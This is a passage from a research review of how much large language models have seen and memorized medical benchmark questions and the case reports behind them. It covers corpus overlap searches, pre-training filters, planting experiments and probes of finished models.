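| MMLU clinical knowledge | 55 of 265 (20.8%) | 87.3% | 88.6% | −1.3 |
| MMLU medical genetics | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | 91.7% | 92.3% | −0.6 |
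| MMLU anatomy | 37 of 135 (27.4%) | 89.2% | 82.7% | +6.5 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 of 272 (29.0%) | 92.4% | 89.1% | +3.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 60 of 144 (41.7%) | 96.7% | 95.2% | +1.4 |
| MMLU college medicine | 47 of 173 (27.2%) | 91.5% | 78.6% | +12.9 |

The difference was statistically significant only for MedMCQA. About a fifth of its questions overlapped, so a gain of 4.6 points on those questions would have raised the total score by about one point. Questions that many websites reproduce may also be about better-known facts, which could explain the gain. With nine comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck is also more than one in three. Most of the other sets had too few overlapping questions for a clear result, such as MedQA, where the 91.7% is 11 questions out of 12.

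The overlap percentages are also hard to compare because they depend on question length. Many MedQA questions describe a patient in a long paragraph, while an MMLU question may be a single sentence, so any page containing that sentence counts as a match. When Singhal and colleagues reduced the string length to 120 characters, overlap rose from 0.9% to 11.15% for MedQA (from 12 questions to about 142), but only from 48% to 56% for MMLU medical genetics. The differences in accuracy stayed similar, and again only one was significant.

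Singhal and colleagues call their method "conservative" because it counts questions that appear without answers. Including these questions raises the overlap count but can hide the effect of overlap. They acknowledge that a search limited to questions with answers would find fewer matches and might show a larger gain. Their search also covered only the base model's corpus, so it would have missed any near-copy of a test question among the 182,822 MedMCQA questions used in Med-PaLM 2's further training.

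The PubMedQA result is harder to believe. The corpus contained passages from about a fifth of the older CPCs in a subscription journal, so it probably contained more than six of the 500 free abstracts that these questions are based on.

The choice of search string probably explains why there were so few matches. The question about statins and atrial fibrillation, for example, is an article title of 89 characters, and a search for the question alone would have found it in any paper that cites the article in full. So few matches suggest that the string also included the context. The benchmark's layout could then have prevented a match with the whole item, for instance if it placed the question after the context, because PubMed prints the title first.

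An abstract could still have matched on 512 consecutive characters, but the layout may have interfered here too. Many abstracts are divided into labeled parts, often shorter than 512 characters. If the benchmark's text left out the labels, no matching string could run from one part into the next. The search with 120-character strings somewhat supports this explanation. If MedQA's 11.15% was again the lowest figure of the nine, PubMedQA's overlap rose at least ninefold from the original 1.2%. That original figure is therefore poor evidence that PaLM 2 had not trained on the abstracts.

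### Removing source articles before training

Developers can also search for overlap before training and delete what they find. Zhao and colleagues did this by applying three filters in sequence to their continued-pretraining text, about 30 million documents from PMC and PubMed.

| Filter | What it removed | Documents | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article identifier | Source articles of PubMedQA and BioASQ | 298,142 | 0.99% |
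| Shared text | Documents sharing 13 consecutive words with a test item | 412,905 | 1.37% |
| Near-duplicates | Documents at least 80% similar to another in the pool | 96,318 | 0.32% |
| Total | | 807,365 | 2.68% |

The first filter compared each document's PubMed number or DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, with lists of articles linked to the test questions. BioASQ is a biomedical test whose questions come with PubMed articles that contain the answers. The PubMedQA list had about 273,500 articles and covered the benchmark's large unlabelled and automatically labelled parts as well as the 1,000 items that people had labelled.

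This filter does not depend on wording, so it removes an article whether the corpus has the abstract or the full text, and however the benchmark has rearranged it. It removed less than 1% of the pool, so protecting a benchmark does not have to mean deleting a whole type of article, such as all case reports. Publishing the identifiers of source articles could allow the same protection for a benchmark made from case reports, but a developer would have to use these identifiers before training.

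The 13-word filter compared the remaining documents with the question, context and answer of every test item. It removed more documents than the first filter, even though the known source articles were already gone. Some of the removed documents may have quoted a test item or its source, but many probably shared only a stock phrase. A review that paraphrased the statin study's results could still have passed all the filters.

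The cleaning applied only to the text that Zhao and colleagues added. They started from existing models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose original training data could have contained the same abstracts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.2% on PubMedQA before the extra training, 78.1% after training on a random selection from the cleaned pool, and 81.5% after training on text selected with their own method. The deleted articles cannot explain these gains, but they may have contributed to the original 77.2%. Because every run used the cleaned pool, the results also cannot show how much the deleted articles would have raised the scores.

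### Exposure that a text search cannot find

Every string search described here would miss the reworded question about the piano tuner. Searching for shorter strings would not help much, since they would match thousands of unrelated documents before they matched the right one. A search for 512 characters can miss even a faithful copy, because software that extracts text from a PDF may keep end-of-line hyphens or insert a page header mid-paragraph. One such change every 80 words is enough to prevent a match.

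Translation removes all shared wording. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* describes a test of GPT-4o and Meditron3, a medical model, on 4,917 cases in ten languages. Performance was similar across languages, although most medical literature is in English. This suggests the models could apply what they learned from English text to questions in other languages. If so, an English case report in the corpus might help a model answer a German question about the same patient. The similar scores could also come from general medical knowledge, so they do not show that the models remembered particular reports.

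Some benchmarks keep an article's facts but none of its sentences. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* used 5,213 cases of genetic disease from 726 publications. Each case is a structured record that lists the patient's signs and symptoms in a standard vocabulary, with an average of 16 terms. The piano tuner's case would become a short list with entries such as "hoarse voice" and "hypertension". A model might still connect this combination with the published case if it is distinctive enough, but a string search would find only the individual terms, in many documents.

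A search of the training data also misses what a system looks up during a test. The agent in *MedAgent-R1* can search PubMed abstracts while it answers questions, including PubMedQA questions. Unless its developers removed the source abstracts from the search index, it could find the conclusion it is supposed to infer.

When a question is made from an article, searching for the article is therefore better than searching for the question. Each of the genetic cases comes from a known publication, so anyone could search an open corpus for its title or identifier. This would find copies of the article regardless of how the question is worded, but it would miss retellings that do not cite the article. It also would not show whether the model had retained anything from the article.

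## Training experiments that measure what a model retains

To measure how much a model retains, researchers add texts to its training data a known number of times, then compare its performance on those texts with its performance on similar texts they left out. They have done this with test questions, biographies, invented facts and research papers, but no study appears to have added case reports and then tested the model on diagnosis.

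### How training stores a text

A model stores its knowledge in its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. At each point in a training text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Much of what the model learns this way is general. In the report on the piano tuner, for example, anatomy learned from many other texts helps the model predict "arch" after "aneurysm of the aortic". But no general knowledge makes "piano" likely after "A 61-year-old", so the model can get better at predicting that word only by storing something about this report.

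Training on a text once changes a model's parameters very little, and training on later texts partly undoes the change. How much remains depends mainly on how often the text was repeated in training, how large the model is and how much other text followed.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every training step. Each step multiplies what remains of earlier updates by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the weight decay. With γλ = 0.00001, for example, 37% of an update remains after 100,000 steps and 5% after 300,000. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that models forgot planted questions even faster than weight decay alone would cause. They estimate from the published training settings that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from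 the first 40% of its training, and the largest Llama 3 model the data from the first 10%.

### Ways to measure retention

The most sensitive measure of retention is likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a text. A stricter measure is verbatim continuation, which tests whether a model given the start of a text reproduces the rest exactly. Carlini and colleagues established this measure in early work on memorization. They found that models reproduce more of the text that is repeated in their training data, and that larger models reproduce more. For test questions, researchers usually measure how much more accurately a model answers questions planted in its training data than similar questions that were not.

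How much a model appears to retain depends on the measure used. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted Wikipedia passages in the training data of the Hubble models, described below. In an 8-billion-parameter model, four copies of a passage were enough to raise its likelihood detectably, but a difference in verbatim continuation appeared only at 16 copies.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish verbatim memorization from factual memorization, which they test by asking questions about facts that appeared in the model's training data only in documents. A diagnostic benchmark made from case reports is mainly vulnerable to factual memorization, because a model can give the diagnosis without being able to recite a sentence of the article.

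### Planted test questions

Bordt and colleagues trained models of four sizes on web text mixed with questions from seven general benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data for comparison. The models discussed below had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that popularized it.

| Parameters | Accuracy on questions left out | Planted 4 times | Planted 12 times | Planted 144 times |
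|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added about 15 points for the 774-million-parameter model, and Bordt and colleagues infer from this that a single copy could add up to 3. Model size also mattered when the amount of training text stayed the same. After training on 7 billion tokens, the smallest model gained 5 points from four copies and the largest gained 20.

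More training text reduced the effect. When the smallest model was trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of a question made no detectable difference. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues planted the questions during one stretch of training and then continued with new text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, the gain had disappeared even for questions planted 144 times. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, part of the gain remained.

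Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. Four copies added about one point and 144 copies added 19. The similar-sized model in the table, trained on roughly 32 billion tokens, gained 16 and 43 points respectively.

Bordt and colleagues also planted four copies of each question in a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this gain had disappeared. A gain of about 2 points remained on two of the four benchmarks, and there was no significant gain on the other two.

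Wei and colleagues' Hubble models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with planted texts appearing up to 256 times. Among the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. This seems to conflict with the one-point gain from four copies in Bordt and Pawelczyk's model. The difference may be partly because their model was trained on 140 tokens per parameter, while the larger Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens had 12.5. In the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens, memorization increased more slowly with the number of copies on nearly all tests.

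When a text appears in training also affects whether the model retains it. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Planting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout. Bordt and colleagues, however, found the largest gains for questions spread evenly through training, so it is not settled which pattern has the largest effect. Both studies found that texts that appeared only early were the least likely to be retained.

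### Whether the memory survives rewording

These experiments mostly tested models on the exact text they had trained on. Questions based on case reports are usually worded differently from the article, and the evidence is mixed on whether memorization carries over to reworded text.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, to the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. The models had to write out solutions rather than choose an answer. With up to 10 copies, they did hardly better than models that had never seen the problems, but with about 100 copies their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero. The models had memorized the solutions but could retrieve them only from the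 original wording.

This may not apply well to diagnosis. The models were tiny by current standards and could solve almost none of the problems without memorization. A written solution can also be hundreds of tokens long, and one wrong step can make it incorrect, while a diagnosis is usually a few words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy fell as solutions got longer.

Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, could not answer the original questions. But models trained on reworded biographies of invented people could answer questions about those people. When the training data had many copies of each biography, the 8-billion-parameter model, given only a person's name, did better if the copies varied than if they were identical.

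Recall also improved when the prompt gave more details. When given most of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens filled in missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after 16 copies, but it did much worse when given only the name. A diagnostic question resembles the easier condition because it gives many details about the patient, although the test prompts reused the biography's wording.

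In a related test, Wei and colleagues planted conversations under invented usernames. Given a description of a person, the larger model picked the right username from ten candidates 34% of the time after training on 64 copies, compared with 10% by chance. It did little better than chance when it had to go from username to description. The first task is closer to a diagnostic question, which also asks for the name that goes with a description.

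Models seem to learn facts well from varied retellings. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and added differently worded documents about each one to the training data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions started at chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents, so each additional document helped less. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained existing models on documents about fictional events and found that structured lists of the facts improved answers least, while more varied documents worked better. A model answering a new question may therefore recall a case more easily if it appeared in a report, a review and a lecture than if the same text appeared three times.

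A model's score can also rise without any memory of the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 (briefly trained the finished model further) on reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out, but mostly did not improve on related benchmarks. Training on thousands of case reports could similarly improve a model's performance on case-report questions in general. Comparing scores on planted reports with scores on reports left out would not detect this gain, because both scores would rise.

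### Research papers planted once

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most closely resembles a journal article appearing in a training corpus. They took OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and repeated its final stage of 50 billion tokens with documents planted in the data. To choose the documents, they matched 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then planted one from each pair at random. They compared the resulting model with the official version, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the planted documents.

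In 4,832 of these pairs, the planted document appeared once and a search had found no long overlap with the earlier training data. These documents were preprints from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites. One copy raised the probability of each token by about 2.2% on average, relative to the document left out. The planted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The effect was clear on average but too small and variable to identify most individual documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other documents, Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of the planted ones.

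For preprints, the effect on likelihood grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. After 32 copies, the average token was about twice as probable as it would have been without them. Documents planted early in this final stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Later training to follow instructions removed only about a tenth of the average effect.

The preprints that Banaei and colleagues left out of the training data also became more probable, by about 4.3% per token, which is more than the 2.3% that a preprint gained from being added to the training data. The model had presumably learned more about their subjects or style from the thousands of other preprints it trained on. If case reports behave similarly, a model may predict a particular report better mainly because it has trained on many others. But Banaei and colleagues measured likelihood across whole documents,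 so a small average change could hide a large one in the few words that name a diagnosis.

### Recall in medical models

Another approach is to test what models already trained on medical text can reproduce from it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* for several models with continued pretraining, most of them based on Meta's Llama models. One was Meditron, a version of Llama 2 trained further on 46,000 clinical guidelines, 16.1 million abstracts from MEDLINE (the main part of PubMed), 4.9 million PMC articles and a little general text.

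Li and colleagues gave each model 50 tokens from a document and let it generate up to 500 more. The table shows how often the output reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

| Text | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Meditron, 7 billion | Meditron, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.23% | 10.48% | 21.78% |
| MEDLINE abstracts | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.59% |
| PMC articles | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.41% |

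The Meditron models rarely recited journal articles, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that memorization is "prevalent" in medical models is misleading for this kind of text. The smaller Meditron recited a passage from about one PMC article in 400, hardly more often than Llama 2 did before the medical training. The larger one did so for about one in 240, though part of that increase is probably due to its size. With looser measures, recall was up to twice as common, which would still leave the rate for PMC articles below 1%. Recall of MEDLINE abstracts did not increase, possibly because Llama 2 had already trained on them.

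A repeated disclaimer also inflates the high rate for guidelines. Li and colleagues read 400 of the passages that the smaller Meditron had recited from guidelines, and 192 contained the same disclaimer from WikiDoc, a medical website. The planting experiments suggest that a model would memorize a notice that appears on many pages.

Li and colleagues call such boilerplate "uninformative" memorization. "Beneficial" memorization covers accurate recall of things like drug information and guidelines, while "harmful" memorization includes private patient details and answer options from benchmarks. Remembering a published case report could count as both beneficial and harmful.

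Li and colleagues also studied fine-tuning on the training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed answer options from these questions and asked the models to supply them. Med-Llama-3, a medical version of Llama 3, reproduced 15.0% of MedQA's missing options exactly, compared with 6.5% for ordinary Llama 3. The rates were closer on MedMCQA, at 18.1% for Med-Llama-3 and 14.2% for Llama 3. Reproducing an option does not prove memorization, because some options are easy to guess and Llama 3 may have seen the questions before.

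Finally, they fine-tuned models on 10,000 hospital records and tested them on the records of other patients. Llama 3's first diagnosis was right in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6%. The model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information, such as names and dates, from the training records, so real improvement and memorization can happen together. Med-Llama-3's accuracy on other patients peaked after seven passes through the records and then fell. Over the next three passes, its rate of verbatim recall rose from 7.5% to 11.6%, so this extra memorization did not help it diagnose new patients.

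### Medical models on recent journal cases

If training on PubMed text greatly improved diagnosis, medical models should outperform the general models they came from. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, using 347 multiple-choice case challenges from *NEJM* and 140 from *JAMA*. They chose recent cases that were unlikely to be in the medical models' additional training data.

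On the NEJM cases, the smaller Meditron scored 4.9%, compared with 26.8% for the chat version of Llama 2. PMC-LLaMA, which had continued pretraining on 4.8 million PMC articles, scored 2.3%. Random guessing would normally score higher, so these results don't show that the models lacked medical knowledge. Dorfner and colleagues report that they had to rearrange the prompt to get comprehensible answers from either model, and both models probably still had trouble with the format. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Meditron on MedQA's training questions, its score on the test questions rose from 27% to 47%, perhaps partly because it had practiced the format.

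The other comparisons were mixed. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical version of Llama 3, scored 74.1% on the NEJM cases, against 74.6% for the general model. The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30.0%, against 64.3% for its general counterpart. Med42-70B, based on Llama 2, scored 56.5%, against 43.5% for the chat version of Llama 2. Additional medical training did not reliably help with new cases, possibly because the general models had already learned much of the material or because the extra training damaged other abilities. These results provide little evidence about recall of cases that were in the training data, since Dorfner and colleagues tried to avoid such cases.

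Newer comparisons are more favourable to medical models, though none repeats the test on *NEJM* and *JAMA* cases. In *Medmarks*, most of the recent medical models beat their general counterparts, with gains on most of the datasets. In one of these comparisons, only the medical model had been trained to reason step by step. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two medical models, but a general model, Qwen3-8B, had the highest average score.

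*MedMeta* (2026) describes a test in which models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Google's MedGemma did better than the general-purpose Gemma without source material, but the two did not differ significantly when both received it. This suggests that medical training mainly helped MedGemma recall information, but that information could have come from general medical knowledge or from particular papers.

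### What this implies for a case report

A model is very unlikely to reproduce verbatim a case report that appears once in trillions of words of training data. If a model that wasn't trained on the report would give each of 30 consecutive tokens a probability of 50%, its chance of generating all 30 would be about one in a billion. If training on the report raised each probability by 2.3%, the average increase that Banaei and colleagues found for preprints, the chance would rise to only about two in a billion.

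If a diagnosis is three tokens long and the model would name it 30% of the time without training on the article, the same increase per token would raise this to about 32%. The true effect could be larger, because an article may repeat its diagnosis many times and an unusual combination of findings may appear in few other texts. It could also be smaller, because a benchmark question changes the wording that came before the diagnosis in the article. Either way, a failure to recite the article would not show that the model had forgotten the diagnosis.

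The number of copies of an article, which is likely to be high for a well-known case, makes a large difference. Bordt and colleagues' results for the 774-million-parameter model allow a rough estimate. If each article raised accuracy on its question as much as a planted copy of the question did, one copy of every article would add up to 3 points to a benchmark score and four copies would add about 15. Rewording would probably reduce these gains, and long training on other text could remove most of them.

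How far these results apply to the strongest models is uncertain, because those models are much larger than the ones in these experiments but also train on more text. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 tokens per parameter. That ratio is closer to the experiments in which a few copies had a clear effect than to those in which the effect almost vanished, but extrapolating from such small models to one this large is unreliable.

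Applying Banaei and colleagues' method to case reports could settle much of this. Researchers would pair similar reports, add one from each pair to an open model's training data and write new questions about both patients. Any difference in accuracy between the two groups of questions would measure how much the model gained from training on the report itself.

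## Asking models to complete or reconstruct known cases

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, but they can probe a finished model with requests that it would be unlikely to answer correctly unless it had trained on a particular text. Researchers have asked models to continue a published case, name an article's journal or authors, and reconstruct a test question from its answer choices. Other probes use the probabilities that a model assigns to text, for example by checking whether a benchmark's questions are more probable in their published order than in other orders. Companies that offer their models only as an online service seldom reveal these probabilities, so researchers mostly run such probes on open models.

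A model may pass a probe by guessing from general knowledge, so success does not prove memorization. Failure does not rule out memorization either. Running the same probe on text that the model cannot have seen would show how often guessing succeeds, but few medical studies include this comparison.

### Continuing a published case

VivaBench is a simulated oral examination that uses 990 case reports from PubMed, all published before the training cutoffs of the models tested. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) checked whether six models had memorized these reports. They gave each model a report's title and first sentence and asked for the second sentence verbatim. One version of the prompt named only PubMed as the source, and another named the journal.

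The table shows how closely the models' text matched the original, measured by ROUGE-L. This score is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Identical texts score 1.

| Model | ROUGE-L, prompt names PubMed | ROUGE-L, prompt names the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.12 | 0.12 |
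| o4-mini | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Chiu and colleagues read the highest-scoring tenth of the outputs and found no exact match. They concluded that the models were unlikely to have directly memorized the reports.

The rise in Gemini's score is probably too large to be due to chance if the test covered all 990 cases. The journal's name might have helped the model recall a few reports, but it could also have helped the model match the journal's house style. On BLEURT, a measure that compares meaning as well as wording, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower when the prompt named the journal (0.26 instead of 0.28). Small changes like these may come from the wording of the prompt alone.

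The lack of exact matches is weak evidence against training on the reports, because the larger Meditron model reproduced a passage from only about one in 240 of the PMC articles it had trained on. At that rate, a model trained on all 990 reports would reproduce a passage from about four of them, and it would reproduce a particular sentence even less often.

The probe also could not test whether the models remembered the diagnosis, since the title in the prompt often contains it. Scores on the examination itself provide better evidence. A model that recognized a case could name the disease from the history and physical examination findings, but at that stage the models ranked the right diagnosis first in only 8% to 17% of cases. With all the findings, they did so in 47% to 69%. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that these higher scores could partly reflect cases in the training data.

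Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, gave models more text to work from. They took 106 vignettes from a book of psychiatric teaching cases and cut each one off at two points, after the third sentence and halfway through. Four models from OpenAI and Google were asked to reproduce the next two or three sentences exactly, or to write a plausible continuation if they did not recognize the text. No model reproduced a sentence. Average ROUGE-L scores were between 0.11 and 0.15, and scores on BLEU-4, which measures matching runs of up to four words, were at most 0.013.

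A longer excerpt should make recall easier, as it did for the biographies that Wei and colleagues planted in their training data. However, Sarma and colleagues report only one average per model, which hides any difference between the two excerpt lengths. The book is also under copyright, and developers may train commercial models not to recite such text, so a model could have memorized more of the book than it reproduced. Sarma and colleagues find the results reassuring but accept that exposure to the book may still have raised the models' diagnostic scores.

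In a similar test, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the first half of each of 180 exam questions and asked for the rest, using two prompts. One named the benchmark, which should help a model that has memorized it, and the other said only that the text was a medical examination question. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.224 with the name and 0.223 without it. Six models did significantly better with the name and four did significantly worse. Nearly verbatim completions were rare, at 10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it.

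These averages are higher than those for the case reports, although the models recited almost nothing. Exam questions probably share more stock phrases. A ROUGE-L score of 0.15 or 0.22 is therefore hard to interpret without a score for similar text that the model has never seen.

### Naming the journal, the authors or the source paper

Chiu and colleagues also asked the models to name the journal from the title alone, and the authors from the title and journal. The models could not do this reliably and often invented references. Chance also affects the journal results, because 226 of the 990 cases came from *Cureus*, and a model that always guessed that journal would be right 23% of the time.

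CPC-Bench, a set of questions based on the NEJM's teaching cases, includes a related task in which a model reads a medical claim and has to identify the paper behind it. Without a search tool, OpenAI's o3 named the right source paper among ten for 27% of the claims, which suggests it had retained a good deal of information about the medical literature.

A model can recall that a paper exists without recalling the case in it. Even if its training data never included the paper, it can learn to connect a claim with the paper from articles that cite it. But the patient's details may appear only in the report itself.

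For example, a model trained on reference lists could reproduce the citation for a report on a hoarse piano tuner without having been trained on the X-ray findings. If the title mentioned the aneurysm, the citation alone would be enough to answer the diagnostic question. A model could also have memorized that the piano tuner had an aneurysm but not which journal reported it. Success on the citation task is therefore weak evidence that o3 had memorized any of the NEJM cases, and the failures on VivaBench are weak evidence that those models had not memorized the cases in that benchmark.

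### Giving nearly the same answer each time

Another probe does not require the original text. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from ten public sets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The researchers checked for contamination with a method based on the idea that a model repeats a memorized answer in almost the same words.

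For each question, they generated one response with the randomness turned off and 50 with it turned on. They treated a random response as a near-copy if its edit distance from the first response was at most 5% of the length. The edit distance is the number of tokens added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. A question counted as contaminated if near-copies made up more than 1% of the random responses, so one near-copy among the 50 was enough.

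By this measure, the contamination ratio was 0.252 for MedGemma-27B (126 of the 500 questions) and 0.118 for Llama-3.3-70B (59 questions). It was 0.004 for GPT-4o, zero for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, and between 0.016 and 0.076 for the other seven models. Zhou and colleagues could not test o3, because OpenAI does not let users adjust the model's randomness.

These ratios may reflect how uniformly a model phrases its answers more than what it memorized. Short or confident answers vary less, and developers can make a model's style more uniform later in training. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and Med42-70B are medical versions of Llama 3 models, so their pretraining was presumably much like that of Llama-3.3-70B. Yet their ratios were only zero and 0.016. If the method mainly detected exposure during pretraining, the three models' ratios would probably be closer.

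Zhou and colleagues then retested the models on 200 questions that the method had not flagged. Accuracy dropped noticeably for a few models, including MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. This could be because memorized answers had raised their earlier scores, or because the flagged questions were easier. The models' reasoning scores, which measure how many steps in an expert's explanation also appear in the model's explanation, hardly changed. The experts wrote their explanations for this study, so the models could not have memorized them.

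### Rebuilding a question from its answer choices

In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal reported a probe that works with any model that produces text. They first gave 14 models a multiple-choice test, then withheld the choices and asked for free-text answers. Finally, they showed a model only the choices and asked it to write the question. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge whether the rebuilt question had the same meaning as the original.

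The main analysis of the rebuilt questions covers twelve of these models and the 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of practice questions for the US licensing examination. PubMedQA could not be tested this way because its choices are always yes, no and maybe. It is the only one of the four benchmarks that comes from journal articles, so the results concern only exposure to exam questions.

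The table shows results for five of the models and the average for all twelve. It gives accuracy separately for questions the model could reconstruct and questions it could not.

| Model | Questions rebuilt | With choices: rebuilt | With choices: not rebuilt | Without choices: rebuilt | Without choices: not rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 68.1% | 58.1% |
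| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 74.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 70.7% | 57.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 62.3% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 43.1% | 28.8% |
| Average of twelve models | 18.0% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 62.9% | 48.4% |

Every model was more accurate on the questions it could rebuild. The average difference was 7.4 points with the answer choices and 14.5 points without them. Models that rebuilt more questions tended to score higher overall (correlation 0.87).

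Nananukul and Kejriwal do not regard this as proof of memorization, mainly because a capable model can often infer a question from its choices. For example, if the choices are a lung tumour, a thyroid tumour, a viral infection of the nerve and an aneurysm of the aortic arch, a model may write a question about hoarseness because all four can paralyse a vocal cord. If it also reproduced a detail that the choices do not imply, such as the patient's job as a piano tuner, that would indicate that it had seen the original question.

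Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the rebuilt questions that the judge had accepted, and neither found a distinctive detail from the original in any of them. Both runs rated 107 as questions a model could infer from the choices and textbook knowledge, and ten as not testing the same point as the original. However, the prompt for rebuilding the questions had told models to keep them as short as possible and not to invent patient details, which discouraged them from including a detail such as a piano.

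The gap in accuracy may also reflect question difficulty, since easy questions may be easier both to answer and to rebuild. When an analysis in the supplement compared different models on the same question, those that could rebuild it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). This is good evidence that the gap mostly reflects differences between questions. It does not rule out memorization, because the models probably trained on many of the same websites and could all have memorized the same questions.

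The odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high for rebuilt questions as for the others, both with and without answer choices. The gap in accuracy is larger without choices because accuracy with choices is close to its ceiling, which leaves less room for a difference, and not because of more memorization.

Two of the authors' other arguments are weaker. The first is that models correctly answered but could not rebuild between 55.9% and 71.0% of all questions, and both correctly answered and rebuilt at most 25.2%. But a model may have memorized a question that it cannot rebuild. The second concerns questions that a provider's larger model answered correctly and its smaller model did not. The larger models rebuilt these less often than other questions, by 6.5 points on average. But these questions are probably harder than average, so one would expect this result with or without memorization.

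Even if memorization explained the whole gap, its effect on the scores would be small. Average accuracy was 82.3% on all the exam questions and 81.0% on those the models could not reconstruct, a difference of 1.3 points. Without the answer choices, the difference was 2.5 points. These figures would understate the effect if the models had memorized many questions they could not reconstruct.

The most useful missing figure is how often a model can rebuild a question it has never seen. In the main text, Nananukul and Kejriwal mention a control with newly written questions, but according to the supplement, these questions tested only the judge. It accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of benchmark questions and rejected all 156 random pairings, but made more mistakes on harder pairs, such as two similar questions about different facts. The researchers do not report giving the twelve models the choices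 from new questions, so inference from the choices could account for most or even all of the 26.8%.

### What happens when the choices are removed

Withholding the answer choices lowered average accuracy on the exam questions from 82.3% to 50.9%, a fall of 31.3 points when calculated before rounding. Accuracy fell least for GPT-5.6 Luna (23.9 points) and most for the two medical models, MedGemma 27B (37.6 points) and MedGemma 4B (40.0 points). The researchers hired a veterinarian to check 50 of the judge's verdicts on free-text answers. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and rated the other borderline.

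Nananukul and Kejriwal think that the models used the choices, either to eliminate implausible answers or to recognize the right one. A model that had memorized the questions with their answers should not have needed the choices, so the drop is evidence against widespread memorization of that kind. But exposure could still make an answer easier to recognize, even if the model could not produce it unaided.

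Part of the fall is also due to questions that nobody can answer without seeing the options. One MedMCQA question, for example, asks for "the true statement" about a type of milk tooth. Such questions may be one reason why average accuracy fell further on MedMCQA (from 76.3% to 40.7%) than on MedQA (from 88.0% to 59.3%).

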